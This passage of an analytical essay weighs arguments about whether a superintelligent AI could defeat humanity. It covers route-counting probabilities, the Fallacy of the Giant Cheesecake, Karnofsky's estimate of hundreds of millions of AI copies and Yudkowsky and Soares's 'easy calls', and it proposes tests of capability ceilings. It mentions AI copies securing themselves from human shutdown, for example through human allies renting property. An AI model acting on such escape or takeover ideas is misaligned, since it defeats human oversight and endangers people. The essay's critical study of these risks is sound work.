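Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point about their own story. In *Resources for Part II*, part of their book's online supplement, they say that a few choices, each plausible by itself, can together make a particular path very unlikely. They are much more confident about the story's ending than about the path to it.

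### Doubting one route and doubting them all

Finding a mistake in the story of Sable doesn't show that every other route to power would fail. If a machine had ten independent ways of seizing power, each with a 5% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would work. People tend to underestimate such probabilities, just as they overestimate the chance that every step in a long plan will succeed.

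But the ten routes may all depend on the same thing. If every route requires the machine to keep running while people try to switch it off, and it has only a 10% chance of doing so, its chance of success is at most 10%, however many routes it has. Anyone who argues from the number of routes therefore has to show that no single obstacle blocks them all.

By 1850, inventors had spent centuries failing to build both flying machines and perpetual motion machines. Someone who predicted then that a design nobody had thought of would eventually work would have been right about flight and wrong about perpetual motion. There was already evidence to distinguish the two, since birds showed that heavy bodies could fly and physicists had found that no machine could create energy. A claim that there is some way to achieve a particular capability needs similar support, such as a working example, a calculation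 from known laws or steady progress on closely related problems.

### From "we cannot rule it out" to "it will happen"

People without such evidence often say that they cannot rule something out, and then treat it as possible. For more than 350 years mathematicians could not rule out a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which showed that a counterexample had never been possible. Likewise, if we cannot say why a machine would be unable to do something, that may be because we don't know enough.

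Something can also be possible without being likely. In his MIT essay, Brooks describes how much storage $400 bought in an iPod. It grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and doubling every year after that would have brought it to about 160,000 by 2017. The best iPhone that year had only 256. Computer shops sold drives that held far more, but most people already had enough room for their music and films. Machines could similarly remain well below what physics allows because nobody wants to pay for more, or because governments forbid it.

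A machine also won't necessarily do something just because it can. Yudkowsky calls the assumption that it will the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it will do so only if it wants to. The same mistake appears in the argument that AI will wipe out humanity because it could, and in the argument that it will save millions of lives because it could develop new medicines. Anyone who makes either argument still has to explain why the machine would choose to do so.

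Yudkowsky finds the fallacy in a common argument that safe AI is impossible because a machine able to rewrite its own program could remove any rule its makers gave it. He replies that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. A machine might likewise have no reason to change its goals.

### What people can argue without a complete list

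We can put a lower bound on what AI could do without knowing everything it could do, just as engineers can be sure that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons without knowing its maximum load. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky assumes only that someone builds a system that can do whatever a remote worker can do at a computer. He then asks how many copies its makers could run.

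He supposes that training the system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The same computing power might instead run 3 million copies 100 times as fast, if the hardware allowed.

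Karnofsky used a report by Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. With her central estimate and the same amount of training, there would be 30 million copies. He says that using all her central estimates would strengthen his point, though the system would arrive later.

This argument avoids most of the trouble with indescribable abilities, because everyone knows roughly what skilled people can do. It does not show that 300 million copies would be as useful as 300 million people, since copies of one mind would have the same blind spots and might struggle to work together. Karnofsky also has to answer the objection that people could turn off the computers. He thinks that so many copies would probably find "some way to achieve security from human shutdown", which is close to the reply that the sceptic at the start of this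 section kept hearing. But he suggests particular methods that critics can examine, such as getting human allies to rent property for the copies.

Physics sets upper bounds on what any mind could do. Light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so nothing a machine does on Earth can affect Mars within two minutes. This limit holds however intelligent the machine is, unless the physics is wrong. But a feat that physics allows may still be too difficult for any machine that people could build.

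Another approach is to name the tasks a machine could do without saying how it would do them. Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which includes hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and designing weapons. This makes some claims testable. For example, researchers can measure how much money a system persuades people to give to charity without understanding why its messages work. But naming a task does not show that it can be done. Karnofsky's version of the list includes developing weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet powerful enough to defeat human armies, which a machine could do only if such weapons are possible.

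Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on predicting the outcome without the path, as a chess player facing Deep Blue can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make. They call predictions about endpoints "easy calls" and predictions about details "hard calls". Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts the date of superintelligence and the steps by which it would defeat humanity among the hard calls. The book's examples of easy calls, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, are that a lottery ticket will lose and that an ice cube will melt in hot water.

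Both predictions are easy because we know a lot about how lotteries and melting ice work. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million combinations and only one wins the jackpot. For the ice cube, we have the laws of heat and long experience of watching ice melt. Nobody has counted the ways a conflict between people and a superintelligence could go, and no such conflict has ever happened. If the machine were better at everything that mattered and had enough resources, its victory might be easy to predict. But Yudkowsky and Soares need to show, among other things, that it would have those advantages, so they can't settle the matter by calling the outcome easy to predict.

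### How to test part of the claim

People can test, one task at a time, the claim that the ceiling is far above human ability. Some results would make the claim more believable, and others would suggest that the best people are already close to the limit.

| Test | Result that favours a high ceiling | Result that favours a low one |
|---|---|---|
| Match a new machine against an older one that already beats people | The new machine wins easily | They perform about equally well |
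| Give very different designs more computing power | They pass the best people and keep improving | They all level off near the best people |
| Compare experts with the best possible answer, where someone can calculate it | The experts are often far from it | The experts nearly always find it |
| Give a stronger and a weaker system the same data and equipment | The stronger one discovers much more | They discover about the same amount |

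Chess endings already allow the third test. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some of these positions are wins that take more than 500 moves against the best defence. No person could find all those moves during a game. But this result covers only chess endings, and experts may be much closer to the limit at diagnosing a broken leg. Testing the general claim would require a wide range of tasks, which researchers should choose before they know the results.

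They would also have to consider other explanations. If every language model levelled off near human ability, the cause might be the human text that all of them learned from, so a system trained in another way would be a better test. If two machines drew all their games, they might both be playing as well as the game allows, or they might share the same weakness.

Such tests directly measure only machines that exist. Brooks expects people to gain experience with many less capable machines before any dangerous ones appear. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long middle range in which they can't easily be shut down but couldn't take over the world, which is where they place Microsoft today. If they are right, researchers could repeat the tests as machines improve and see whether progress slows. But the earlier results would be a poor guide if ability jumped suddenly.

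Testing the foresight claim requires a different experiment. Before an AI system attempts a set of difficult engineering problems, experts could write down every approach they think might work and seal the list. Other experts would then predict which of the system's designs would succeed, before anyone built them. If nearly all the successful designs used approaches on the list, people would have foreseen more than the claim suggests. If many used other approaches, the result would support the claim. If the second group had also rejected those designs as unworkable, researchers would have measured strong cognitive uncontainability in a real system.
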